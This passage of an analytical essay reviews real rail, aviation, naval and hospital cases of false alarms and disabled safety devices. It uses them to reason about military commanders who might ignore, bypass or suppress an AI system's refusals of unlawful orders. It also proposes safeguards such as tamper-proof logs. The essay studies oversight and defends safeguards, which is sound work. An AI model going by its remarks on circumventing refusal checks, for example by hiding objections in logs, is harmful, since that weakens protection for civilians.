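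The comparison has limits. The first brake application on Tangmere was only a response to a late button press. It did not mean there was danger ahead, and the crew could see why it had happened. An AI refusal is a judgement about the order itself, so a commander might take it more seriously or resent it more. The driver and fireman were also risking their own lives, while a commander who gets around a refusal usually is not.

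### Cutting the power

Some crews have interfered with a system by cutting its power. AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014 on its way from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people on board. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) summarises the official findings in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015). A cracked solder joint had caused repeated failures in the units that limit how far the rudder can move. During the flight, the pilots received four cautions about this fault in 14 and a half minutes.

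The pilots of AirAsia flight QZ8501 handled the first three rudder limiter warnings well, according to The Jakarta Post (2015). Investigators suspected that after the fourth, one of the pilots pulled a circuit breaker to reset the computer that controls the limiter. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* explains that this was outside the recommended procedures. It disconnected the autopilot and changed how the aircraft responded to the controls. Nine seconds passed before anyone took manual control, and the pilots apparently misunderstood each other. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and did not recover.

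Each caution was for a real fault, and the pilots were probably trying to repair the system rather than silence it. The case is therefore poor evidence for a cry-wolf effect and is closer to the fatigue that the Ukrainian air-raid alerts seemed to cause. As at Wootton Bassett, cutting off one troublesome function also removed others that the crew needed. A commander who replaced an AI model because of its refusals might similarly lose its objections, or its ability to notice that two units had the same target.

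The airline had also received the message many times. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rudder problem cited in air crash* (2015) reported that the airline's maintenance records listed 23 similar problems in the previous year, nine of them in December. If engineers had found the crack on any of those occasions, the pilots would have had nothing to reset. According to Airwise's *Faulty Component, Crew Response Factors In AirAsia Crash*, the investigators described a sequence involving the component, its maintenance and the crew's actions, rather than a single underlying cause.

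The crash of Northwest Flight 255 at Detroit on 16 August 1987 shows how easily someone could mistake an alarm's loss of power for a deliberate act. The pilots tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft had an alarm for this mistake, but it had no power and did not sound. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the taxi checklist, and that the alarm's lack of power was a contributing factor.

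Investigators traced the loss of power to a single circuit breaker. The NTSB could not determine how the breaker had interrupted the current, and its accident record notes that investigators found no malfunction in it. A pilot may have pulled it to stop a nuisance alarm, but it may also have failed. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) relayed a newspaper report that the manufacturer had warned airlines in four letters that breakers of this type were unreliable, and that one had recently failed on another Northwest aircraft. Without proof of tampering, such as the duct tape on the whistle at Chase, the case should not count as an example of a crew disabling an alarm.

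### Guam: an agency suppresses a warning

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill while approaching the airport on Guam in bad weather. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, a summary by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control.

The radar system on Guam included software that could warn controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low, so that they could alert the pilots by radio. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the investigation, states that settings prepared in March 1993 had restricted the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which is less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles. The warnings therefore did not cover the area around the airport. The change was intended to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts.

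The chronology does not give the number of nuisance alerts, but there may have been a great many. Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at other US facilities were nuisances. The FAA had a real problem, and its staff could reasonably have worried that controllers would start ignoring the warnings. But the scale of the change is hard to defend. If most of the nuisance alerts came from a few places or a few routine manoeuvres, the FAA could perhaps have excluded only those. Engineers improved the warning itself when they redesigned the ground-proximity alarms in cockpits.

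The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach properly and to the other crew members' failure to check his actions. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training and the FAA's suppression of the warning as contributing factors. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators believed the warning system could have helped prevent the crash but did not cause it.

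The settings were still in place at the time of the crash, and the NTSB found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate. After the crash, inspectors checked 191 such systems in the United States and corrected errors at three airports. These errors suggest that faults in a silent system can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. FlightGlobal described them as software errors, so they are not evidence that other facilities had also suppressed their warnings on purpose.

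### Washington: too many alarms to notice one

An organisation can also make an alarm useless without switching it off. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, according to the NTSB's full investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The equipment that detects trains on each section of track had failed to register the stopped train, so the automatic control system treated the section as empty.

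The control centre's computer system raised alarms about faulty track circuits. According to IEEE Spectrum, about 5,000 alarms a week falsely showed a track as occupied and another 3,000 falsely showed one as vacant. That is about one alarm every 75 seconds. *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the NTSB's finding that, with so many routine alarms, nobody could have expected the controllers to know that a collision was coming.

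The faulty circuit had been giving wrong readings for five days. Train drivers passed over it in that time but did not report a problem, because sudden drops in their speed commands were a normal part of the job. Managers put a low priority on fixing the control system. The false alarms had made the signs of a real fault look ordinary even to people who never saw the control centre's screens.

The West African air traffic controllers described earlier also received alerts that were almost all false, but only about one a day, and most said they analysed each one. The Metro's controllers could not have checked 8,000 alarms a week. Likewise, a headquarters that issues 20 orders a day could examine each refusal from an inaccurate AI system, but it could not do so if it used the same system to screen thousands of automatically generated targets.

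### Crews and organisations

| Case | What happened to the device | Who was responsible | Known or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, 1987 | Tape muffled the whistle | Unknown | Unknown, though the sound was irritating |
| Northwest 255, 1987 | The take-off alarm lost power | Unknown, possibly nobody | Unknown |
| Guam, 1997 | New settings blocked nearly all warnings | The FAA | Numerous nuisance alerts |
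| Washington Metro, 2009 | Routine alarms made real ones impossible to notice | Metro managers, who gave repairs a low priority | About 8,000 false alarms a week |
| AirAsia 8501, 2014 | A reset cut power to a flight computer | Apparently a pilot | Repeated, accurate fault messages |
| Wootton Bassett, 2015 | An open valve blocked automatic braking | The driver and fireman | Fear of delay, after a horn that was hard to hear |

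Guam and Washington, the two cases with a documented record of false or nuisance alarms, were both failures by organisations. The crews in the other cases had more immediate problems, such as a train that was about to stop or a message that kept coming back. Two organisations are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a crew sees only its own alarms, whereas an organisation receives complaints from all users and can see how often the system is wrong.

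A crew that disables a safety system usually affects one vehicle, and the crew is on board. The crew also breaks a rule, so a supervisor who finds a taped whistle or an open valve knows that something is wrong. When an organisation disables a system, it can affect everyone the system was protecting, and it may not break any rule. The people who changed the settings on Guam would not be on the aircraft, and the pilots of Flight 801 could not have restored the warning from their cockpit.

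Seals, recorders and inspectors can reveal that a crew has disabled a safety system, but they help little when the organisation itself has approved the change. Someone outside the organisation then has to check, as the inspectors of the 191 systems did after the Guam crash. A defence ministry would also need an outside check if it chose a model that refused less often, because the staff using it might not know which orders it would no longer refuse.

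An organisation is also better able than an individual to fix the cause of false alarms. The driver of Tangmere could only put up with the automatic braking or get around it, but his employer could have fitted a horn that drivers could hear. The FAA had engineers who could study the nuisance alerts. Similarly, a single commander cannot retrain an AI model, but a ministry could collect false refusals from all its commands and ask the supplier to correct them.

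Organisations can also influence whether crews disable a device without telling them to. West Coast Railways never told its crews to open the valve, but it stopped sending inspectors and did not look at the recorders. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to Amtrak after the Chase collision, describes similar neglect. Amtrak owned the line and did not let Conrail test Conrail's crews there by showing them restrictive signals. In an earlier federal review, some Amtrak supervisors had said they believed they would be disciplined if their checks delayed a train, which would give them a strong reason not to look for tape on a whistle.

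### Hindsight, missing cases and rival causes

Investigators examine bypasses that precede a crash or a near miss, and rarely hear about the others. We therefore know that a bypass preceded the Wootton Bassett incident, but not what share of bypasses lead to an accident.

That share may be very small. RAIB cites industry figures showing that British trains pass only about one in 50,000 red signals they approach. A driver who came to ten red signals each working day would pass one about every 20 years. Steam locomotive drivers may pass more, because they see and hear less. Even so, a crew could leave the valve open for years without needing the protection, and would learn from experience that opening it was harmless. A commander who gets around an AI system's refusals would have much the same experience if unlawful orders were rare.

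Accident reports also leave out the occasions when a device worked, so we need statistics on the whole railway. British trains passed over 500 signals at danger a year in the late 1990s, but fewer than 300 in 2014/15, and the risk from such incidents almost halved between 2003 and 2006. RAIB's source attributes the improvement partly to the protection system that Tangmere's crew had disabled, and also to drivers' professionalism and better driving policies. The figures suggest that the system helped, but they don't isolate its contribution.

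Knowing the outcome can make a disabled device look more important than it was. Investigators try to guard against this. RAIB labels a factor "probable" or "possible" when it is not certain, and it used "possible" for several influences on Tangmere's driver, including a speed-limit board that workers had put in the wrong place. He saw the board during the second warning, which may be why he connected that warning with the speed limit and not with the yellow signal. The NTSB likewise did not settle on an explanation for the loss of power to the takeoff warning system on Northwest 255.

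Most of the accidents had other serious causes. The driver at Chase was impaired by marijuana, his brakeman was not watching the signals either, and the passenger train was going at least 15 mph faster than its limit. On Guam, the captain was tired and inadequately trained. Investigators list such factors without estimating how much each one mattered. RAIB's calculation of where Tangmere would have stopped is an exception, because an automatic brake responds predictably. Nobody can calculate in the same way how an impaired driver would have responded to a whistle.

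Schedule pressure can cause accidents on its own, and it can also be a reason for disabling a device. At Wootton Bassett, the crew opened the valve to avoid a delay, so the pressure and the bypass are not competing explanations. A more accurate device might not have helped much, since any brake application, justified or not, would have made the train late.

Testimony is also weak evidence, because people who have disabled a safety device have good reason to hide it. The freight crew at Chase said they had tested the cab signals at both ends of their locomotives, but the recorder data indicated that the locomotives had not moved in the way the test required. After Tangmere stopped, the fireman closed the valve while the driver was telling the signaller that the previous signal had been green. Railway staff at first treated the incident as a signal fault. The driver may have believed what he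 said, but investigators needed the recorder to establish what had happened. Even then, they had to infer the valve's position from the brake data because the recorder channel for the valve was broken. An armed force that wanted to know how often its staff got around an AI system's refusals would need a log that staff could not switch off along with the refusals.

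## Air defence and other military cases

An air-defence crew that obeys a false alarm may shoot down a friendly aircraft, whereas a train crew loses only a few minutes. Ignoring a true alarm may lose a crew its ship. On the American frigate USS Stark, a sailor had silenced the missile alarm before two missiles hit, but it is hard to tell how much difference the alarm would have made.

### USS Stark, 1987

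On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran but not with the United States, and the ship was in international waters. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The copy of the report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act has the investigators' opinions blacked out, but it includes a minute-by-minute account of the attack.

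The crew had known about the Mirage for about an hour. An American radar plane was tracking it, and another warship, USS Coontz, was relaying its position. At about 20:15, Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who was then in charge of the ship's defence, to watch it closely. At about 20:50, the sailor who operated the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles, left for the toilet. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send it a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer answered, "No, wait".

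The jet turned towards Stark at about 21:05, and nobody in the ship's combat information centre noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07 and its second a minute later. By then the officer had seen the turn. He tried to reach the captain, ordered radio warnings and allowed a sailor to arm the chaff launchers, which release metallic strips to confuse a missile's radar. Stark, which never fired a weapon, was hit at about 21:09 and again 20 to 30 seconds later.

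#### The muted alarm

Stark also carried the SLQ-32, a receiver that picks up radar signals and identifies their source. If it identified an incoming missile, it showed a symbol on the operator's screen and sounded an alarm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had turned off the sound. He later said the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

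Some of those alarms may have been false, and others may have been nuisance alarms. Iraqi aircraft had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf, so the receiver could have picked up real missiles that were heading for other ships. The operator kept the symbol on his screen, so he had disabled only the part of the warning that interrupted his work. A military staff might do something similar with an AI system by sending its objections to a log, where someone would have to look for them, instead of showing them on the planning screen.

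Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile symbol, although specialists insisted that the symbol was very hard to overlook. The Institute suggests that the receiver's library of radar signals might have been flawed or out of date, that the Iraqi pilot might have jammed the receiver, or that the operator might have looked away while answering the tactical action officer. In trials three days earlier, a ship of the same class had sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets. It is therefore unclear whether Stark's sensors gave timely warning of the missiles. If the receiver did not recognise them, the alarm would presumably have stayed silent even with the sound on.

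If the operator had merely looked away, the alarm might have given the crew a few extra seconds. The Institute thinks chaff could have worked even very late, and attributes the casualties to the second missile. But the Navy's investigators found that the first missile did more damage, even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning fuel further into the ship. A warning in time to stop only the second missile might not have saved most of the victims.

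#### The other failures

The crew had other warnings. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)* records that the SLQ-32 picked up the jet's own radar, and according to the Institute's account, that radar locked on to the ship twice. A lookout saw a missile coming and reported it, but the report did not reach the tactical action officer. If he did not act on the jet's approach or the first lock-on, one more alarm might not have changed his mind, although a missile alarm would have been harder to explain away.

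The Phalanx was also in standby throughout the attack, its operator was still away, and the weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack began. Brindel told reporters that he had kept the Phalanx in manual mode to keep it from firing on friendly aircraft or ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. Industry sources questioned this explanation because a crew could set the gun to look only for objects as fast as a missile. If Brindel's explanation is right, he restricted the gun for fear of a false alarm before it had made any such mistake. The missiles also approached near the edge of the area the gun could cover, so it might have missed them even in automatic mode.

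Above all, the crew presumed that the jet was friendly. Iraq was almost an ally, and Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. These aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The tactical action officer thought this jet was unlikely to attack, although Navy briefers had told the crew that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

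The record of 330 missions was weaker evidence than it might have seemed. Even if every one of those jets could have attacked an American warship, the risk on the next flight could still have been as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A radio call would have taken almost no effort, so it was worth making even if the risk was far lower than that. Three days earlier, the crew of Coontz had questioned an approaching Iraqi jet by radio, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship, and the precautions did no harm.

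The House Armed Services Committee concluded, in a report that Time quotes, that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, but that some actions could have made one less likely. Brindel and the ship's weapons officer received reprimands and were to leave the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The muted alarm may have contributed to the deaths, but there is stronger evidence that the presumption that the jet was harmless did.

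### HMS Sheffield, 1982

The Falklands War provides better evidence of a cry-wolf effect. On 4 May 1982, an Argentine Exocet hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the attack, gone to action stations and fired chaff. But controllers on the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible told Sheffield that the warning was false, according to Air University's *Death of the 42s*. Naval Gazing (2018) similarly reports that the controller on Invincible took Glasgow's reports for further false contacts. Sheffield's crew did not go to action stations. The attack killed 20 people and injured 26, a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2001).

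STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* summarises a 2006 statement by Nick Batho, the ship's air-defence officer. In the days before the attack, the fleet had received numerous false alarms from lookouts for the Argentine jets' radar, and each time the aircraft turned out to be a friendly Sea Harrier. Batho recalled that this made everyone more sceptical of such reports.

He was speaking 24 years later, after years of public blame for the loss of the ship, so his account may be inaccurate or self-serving. But the controllers on Invincible, who had no part in his defence, reacted as a cry-wolf effect would predict. Glasgow's crew had detected the radar themselves, while the people on Sheffield had only a second-hand report and another ship's opinion that it was wrong. If a higher headquarters dismissed an AI system's objection and told the unit only that the system had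 made another mistake, the unit would likewise have little basis for disagreeing.

Responding to false alarms would also have used up the ship's defences. Batho said that Sheffield had 48 chaff rockets and that a full defensive pattern required 16, so three full responses to false alarms would have left none for a real attack. Each needless response would have made the next one riskier, because the crew could not easily replace the rockets. An AI system's objections would have a similar effect if each one took up the time of the only lawyer on duty.

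Other factors made the warning less convincing or less useful. British intelligence had said that Argentina had not yet fitted its Exocets to those jets, so Batho expected an attack with ordinary bombs. He had left the operations room to check the height of the clouds, because bomber pilots would need to see the ship. The ship's own radar-warning receiver could not detect the jets while the crew was using satellite communications. Batho described this as a calculated risk, so false alarms were not the reason the crew lost the receiver's warning.

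In 2006 the Ministry of Defence published the official board of inquiry's findings on the loss of HMS Sheffield (MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006). The board believed that quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack, and it criticised the absence of key officers and the crew's inexperience (UK Defence Journal, *Peace and the Royal Navy*). Those findings do not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because an officer who expects another false alarm has less reason to stay at his post, and an inexperienced crew may find it harder to recognise a real alarm.

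### Israel, 1973

A government that responds to a false alarm may have to mobilise an army. In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in mid-May, including one from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian with access to his country's leaders. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war was very unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, was more worried. The army called up some reservists, moved equipment forward and hurried to form new units. No attack came, and the alert ended in August. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked while most Israeli reservists were still at home.

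Historians often say the May alert contributed to that surprise. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had explained why he did not take the third threat seriously: Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. The account is second-hand, and Sadat had reason to present his postponed attacks as a clever trick. But Egypt did hold repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, which made its real preparations look routine.

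The May alert also improved Zeira's reputation. He had been right when more cautious colleagues were wrong, so they had more reason to believe him when he again said that war was unlikely. This differs slightly from the cry-wolf effect, because people also trusted a reassurance more, rather than only trusting warnings less. Similarly, if an AI system objected to a strike that turned out to be harmless, officers who saw this might put more trust in whoever had told them to ignore the objection, even if that person had only been lucky.

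Other historians give the false alarm less weight. Israeli intelligence officers already believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Zeira dismissed the warnings of an attack in May because of this theory, which Israelis came to call "the concept", so the false alarm cannot have caused his belief in it. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the intelligence service's persistence with the theory. In 2003, the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski put the main blame on two senior intelligence officers, including Zeira, whose strong need for certainty made them unreceptive to contrary evidence.

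Israel's response to Marwan's later warning also counts against a strong cry-wolf effect. His earlier warning had been wrong, but when he warned Israel again on the night before the October attack, its leaders believed him. They ordered a large mobilisation the next morning, though only hours before the fighting started. The false alarm probably made them somewhat more complacent, but they could well have made the same mistake without it.

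It is also unclear whether the May alarm was false. The political scientist Michael Handel pointed out that mobilisation may persuade an enemy to delay or cancel an attack, after which nobody can be sure whether the mobilisation was necessary. Commanders who cancel a strike because an AI system objects may face the same uncertainty. If they never find out whether civilians were in the target building, they may remember only the lost opportunity and count a correct objection as a false alarm.

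### When disbelief was right

Some officers might have started a nuclear war if they had believed every warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have detected real missiles, and within minutes established that there was no attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system.

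On 3 June 1980, American command posts again received warnings of missiles, but the number of missiles reported kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which showed no attack. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The fault produced another false warning three days later.

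Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had less information. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radars could not have detected the missiles that early, so the lack of radar detections was little evidence either way. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said that he had not been certain, but that he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles and did not fully trust the new satellite system. The likely cause of the alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

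Launching nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm could have been as disastrous as ignoring a real attack, so these officers would have been wrong to treat the alarms like an airport alarm, where an unnecessary search does little harm. Under the rule in the theory section, when the two mistakes are equally bad, people should act only if the warning is more likely to be true than false.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000, and the system would detect any real attack. The odds that an alarm is real are then about 1 to 100. If a second, independent set of sensors would detect 95% of real attacks but shows nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 2,000. The officers at NORAD could check other sensors in this way, but Petrov had to rely mostly on his judgement that such a small attack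 was implausible.

The officers took precautions that they could reverse instead of simply ignoring the alarms. A bomber crew can shut down engines it has started, and the crew of Coontz could unload its missile. If commanders had similar options, such as delaying a strike while a drone took another look, they would have less reason to dismiss an AI system's objection.

Disbelieving an alarm is not generally safe. Petrov's reasoning would have led him to the wrong conclusion if the United States had really launched five missiles. We admire his decision partly because we know the alarm was false, though the reasons he gave were sound given the information he had.

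### When crews trusted too much

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had the opposite problem. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an enemy radar-homing missile. The jet's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after another misclassification.

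The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Automatic operation made more sense for a heavy missile attack, when the crew would have no time to examine each target.

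The crew that shot down the Tornado also thought a missile was coming for them. They had a strong reason to fire, and a mistake would harm someone else. A commander has less reason to believe an AI system's objection to a strike, so the Patriot case doesn't show that commanders would defer to a system that told them to hold fire. They might defer too much to a system's target recommendations and still ignore its objections.

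#### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier's group. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

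Two systems should have helped the crew recognise the jets. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) lets a ship query an aircraft electronically, and a friendly aircraft answers. Link 16 is a data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft. Both had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working properly.

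The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, and the crew mistook them for missiles. People usually rely on a warning system's silence as a sign of safety, but on Gettysburg, anyone who thought the IFF worked could take the missing friendly signal as a sign of danger.

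Sailors who had dealt with the faults had good reason to distrust the system, but they did not properly report the faults up the chain of command. An unreliable machine can make people cautious only if they know about its faults. A shift that took over an AI system with its refusals disabled would not know this unless the screen showed whether the refusal check was working, as well as its result.

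The faulty systems were only part of the explanation. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group. The crew had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and does not mention the IFF.

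The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information he had. More scepticism about one screen might therefore have stopped him from firing, even if the software had not been repaired. But the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, so the people who built and maintained the system were partly responsible.

### False alarms, misses and misplaced trust

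Most of these cases had several causes. The table gives the most likely source of the harm in each, and the main reason to doubt it.

| Case | What probably did the most harm | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | A miss by the intelligence service | The false alarm in May may have made its reassurance more convincing |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980, and Petrov, 1983 | Nothing, because people doubted the false alarms | A real attack might have met the same doubt |
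| Sheffield, 1982 | Earlier false alarms, which made a true warning less credible | Key officers were absent, and the ship's own receiver could not detect the jets |
| Stark, 1987 | Misplaced trust in an aircraft presumed friendly | The sensors may have missed the missiles, and the audible alarm was off |
| Patriot, 2003 | Misplaced trust in false alarms | The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide |
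| Gettysburg, 2024 | Misplaced trust in faulty identification systems | Poor training and teamwork also contributed |

False alarms can therefore do harm both when people believe them and when people have heard too many. Training that made crews more sceptical might have saved the Tornado but worsened the response on Sheffield. Crews would benefit more from a way to tell which warnings to believe, such as a second sensor or information about recent faults.

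Among the accident and military cases, Stark is the only fairly clear example of a crew member disabling a device because of false or nuisance alarms, and there is no clear proof that this caused the deaths. The crew member disabled only the warning's sound, and the only explanation is his own, given when he had reason to defend himself. The uncensored parts of the Navy's investigation do not mention it. Nobody established why someone taped over the locomotive whistle at Chase, and agency staff, not a crew, suppressed the altitude warnings on Guam.

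Military crews may disable alarms more often than public records show. Researchers who inspected cars and surveyed factory safety specialists found that many people disabled devices they disliked. No comparable public count exists for warships or air-defence batteries, and governments often withhold their investigators' findings. A sailor can also turn an alarm back on at the end of a watch, and if no missile comes, nobody has a reason to ask about it.

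## Redesigns and trials that restored trust in safety systems

If false alarms teach people to ignore a warning, people should respond again once false alarms become rare or easy to recognise. Engineers and hospitals have redesigned several systems with that aim. Most counted alarms before and after the change, but few measured how people responded, so the evidence that trust returned is weaker than the evidence that the alarms improved.

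### Ground-proximity warnings

Crews sometimes fly a working airliner into a hill or the sea because they don't know how low they are. US regulators therefore required airlines to install ground-proximity warnings by December 1975. Just before the deadline, the airlines' trade association reported alarms during normal climbs, in high-altitude cruise and on correct approaches over flat land. It feared the industry would end up with "a black box that nobody trusts". The Federal Aviation Administration agreed. *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, its rule change from that November, let airlines fly with the system out of action until September 1976 while engineers fixed it and collected data on its reliability.

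The regulator allowed airlines to disable a safety device for nine months so that pilots would trust it later. A defence ministry could similarly record which orders a new AI system would have refused, without enforcing the refusals, until engineers had removed the worst errors. The system would provide no protection during that period.

Unwanted warnings were still common two decades later. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995) covers 113 warnings that crews in Australia reported in nine months of 1994. The crews classed 66 as nuisances, 21 as technical faults and 26 as genuine. They took no action after 51 warnings, mainly because they could see the terrain. The Bureau concluded that crews tended to look outside first and climb afterwards, although safety guidance was to climb at once unless they could confirm in clear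 daylight that the warning was false. It also thought that some of the "nuisance" warnings were genuine, so the crews may have underrated the system.

The early system measured the distance to the ground below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In the 1990s, Honeywell introduced an enhanced system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored database of terrain, obstacles and runways. AeroSafety World (2008) published figures from the system's creator, Don Bateman, showing that unwanted warnings fell gradually, from 3.10 per 1,000 flights in 1996 to 1.17 in 1998, 0.69 in 2000 and 0.03 in 2003.

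The 2003 figure applies only to aircraft with satellite positioning and the latest software and database. Bateman (2008), in *Indispensable Upgrades*, complained that many airlines had never updated their databases, although Honeywell supplied the updates free. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) presents Honeywell's analysis of over 18 million flights. About 44% of the terrain alerts occurred because the destination runway was not in the database, and only about 2% because an aircraft was descending too early or heading for terrain or an obstacle. An AI system that refused orders based on old maps and expired legal clearances would need the same kind of updates.

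#### Did pilots respond better?

Britain's aviation regulator examined flight recordings from April 2005 to March 2006. According to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*, the recordings contained 12 genuine urgent warnings, and crews reacted to all of them in good time. Yet the regulator estimated that false and nuisance warnings were still about seven times as frequent as genuine ones, so only about one warning in eight was genuine. Students in the chemical plant experiment mostly ignored similarly unreliable alarms when they could not check them.

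The pilots may have responded because they had so little experience of false alarms. The regulator expected about 26 urgent warnings per million flights, so a pilot who made 500 flights a year would hear one about every 77 years. At the 1996 rate, the same pilot would have heard an unwanted warning about every eight months. The two counts may not cover exactly the same alerts, but the 1996 rate is more than 100 times higher. A low predictive value may do little damage to trust if people hardly ever hear the alarm. For an AI system, the number of false refusals each commander sees could therefore matter as much as the share of refusals that are false.

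Twelve warnings are too few to settle the question, and pilots also train to respond. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that pilots most often responded to the enhanced system's alerts in two seconds, but the recordings stopped after ten seconds, so they left out slower responses. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports that the rate of accidents in which crews flew into terrain had fallen by a factor of seven since 1998, but this may reflect the extra time the enhanced system gave pilots to act, as well as any greater trust in it.

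Some pilots still disbelieved correct warnings. In May 2012, a pilot was demonstrating a new Sukhoi airliner near Jakarta when the system began to warn of terrain. According to Bateman (2015), in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?*, the pilot ignored 38 seconds of alerts and switched the equipment off because he believed the database was wrong. The aircraft hit a mountain. This is a clearer case than USS Stark of someone disabling a correct warning because he thought it was false, although Bateman does not suggest that earlier false alarms caused the pilot's disbelief.

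The database also works poorly where obstacles move. *Class A Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS) for Offshore Helicopter Operations* (2017) found that the database caused many nuisance warnings at sea, where large ships and construction barges come and go. Clapp and Howson used recordings of normal flights to adjust the warnings that don't depend on the database. A military AI system might have a similar problem in a war where medical staff move their hospitals and displaced families shelter in schools.

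### Hospital monitors

On a 24-bed cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, patient monitors once sounded about 88,000 alarms a week, or one every seven seconds. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that the hospital cut this to 10,000 a week, or about one a minute, and that nurses responded quickly to all the remaining alarms.

Staff had found that most of the low-level "warning" alarms did not need a sound. The hospital silenced these but upgraded a few, such as the alarm for a pause in heart rhythm, to "crisis" level (Peoria Public Radio, 2014). Nurses could also adjust the settings for individual patients. The hospital thus sorted its alarms by whether anyone needed to act on them, whereas the FAA on Guam had suppressed nearly all of the low-altitude warnings.

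The result is what the cry-wolf account predicts, but the hospital changed several things at once. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* notes that the hospital also required staff to respond to every clinically significant alarm. The rule may have improved responses by itself, though nurses could hardly have followed it when an alarm sounded every seven seconds. No one filed an incident report involving a cardiac alarm after the project, but staff may not notice or report every missed alarm.

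Other hospitals have had mixed results:

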